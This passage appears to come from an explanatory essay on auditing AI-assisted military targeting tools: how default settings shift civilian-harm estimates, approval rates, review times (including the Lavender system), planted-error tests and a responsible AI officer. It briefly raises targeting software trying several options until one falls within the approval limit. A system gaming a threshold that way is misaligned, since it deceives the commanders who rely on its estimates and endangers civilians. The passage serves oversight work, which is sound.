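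The auditor can test how much a default matters by changing it and rerunning old estimates. Suppose the software measures to the nearest building by default, and measuring to the weakest building instead pushes 60 of 500 past estimates above the approval limit. The default then determined who could approve 12 percent of the strikes. The auditor should also ask how many options the software tried before it found one within the limit, and whether anyone rechecked that option.

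If commanders approve 98 percent of strike recommendations, they may be approving them automatically, or analysts may have removed the bad ones earlier. An auditor should therefore include the recommendations that analysts rejected, and compare strikes whose estimates are based on recent observation with those whose estimates are based on old population data. If commanders approve both kinds equally often and equally quickly, they are probably paying little attention to the quality of the estimate.

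Review times also need careful interpretation. Early reports said that Israeli officers had only seconds to review targets from a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much confidence in a target commanders had decided to require. An auditor who looked only at review times would miss that threshold. But if a commander approved a complicated strike in 20 seconds, the auditor can reasonably ask what the commander could have considered in that time.

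Planted errors give more direct evidence. In an exercise, the auditor might label a school as a warehouse, leave out one floor of an apartment building or use a population figure from before the war. Some tests should leave out a warning, because people may catch a wrong statement more easily than a missing one. The number of tests also matters, because reviewers who catch all 20 planted errors could be missing as many as 14 percent of such errors in general, at the 95 percent confidence level.

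CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends that military units appoint a responsible AI officer to document flaws in these systems and mistakes by their users, much as units already report accidents. That officer could collect the evidence for all these checks but should not be the only person answerable for the settings. For example, the file should record who chose the figure for the share of residents assumed to have fled a neighborhood, the evidence for it and when someone must review it. The person who chose the figure must change it if residents return.
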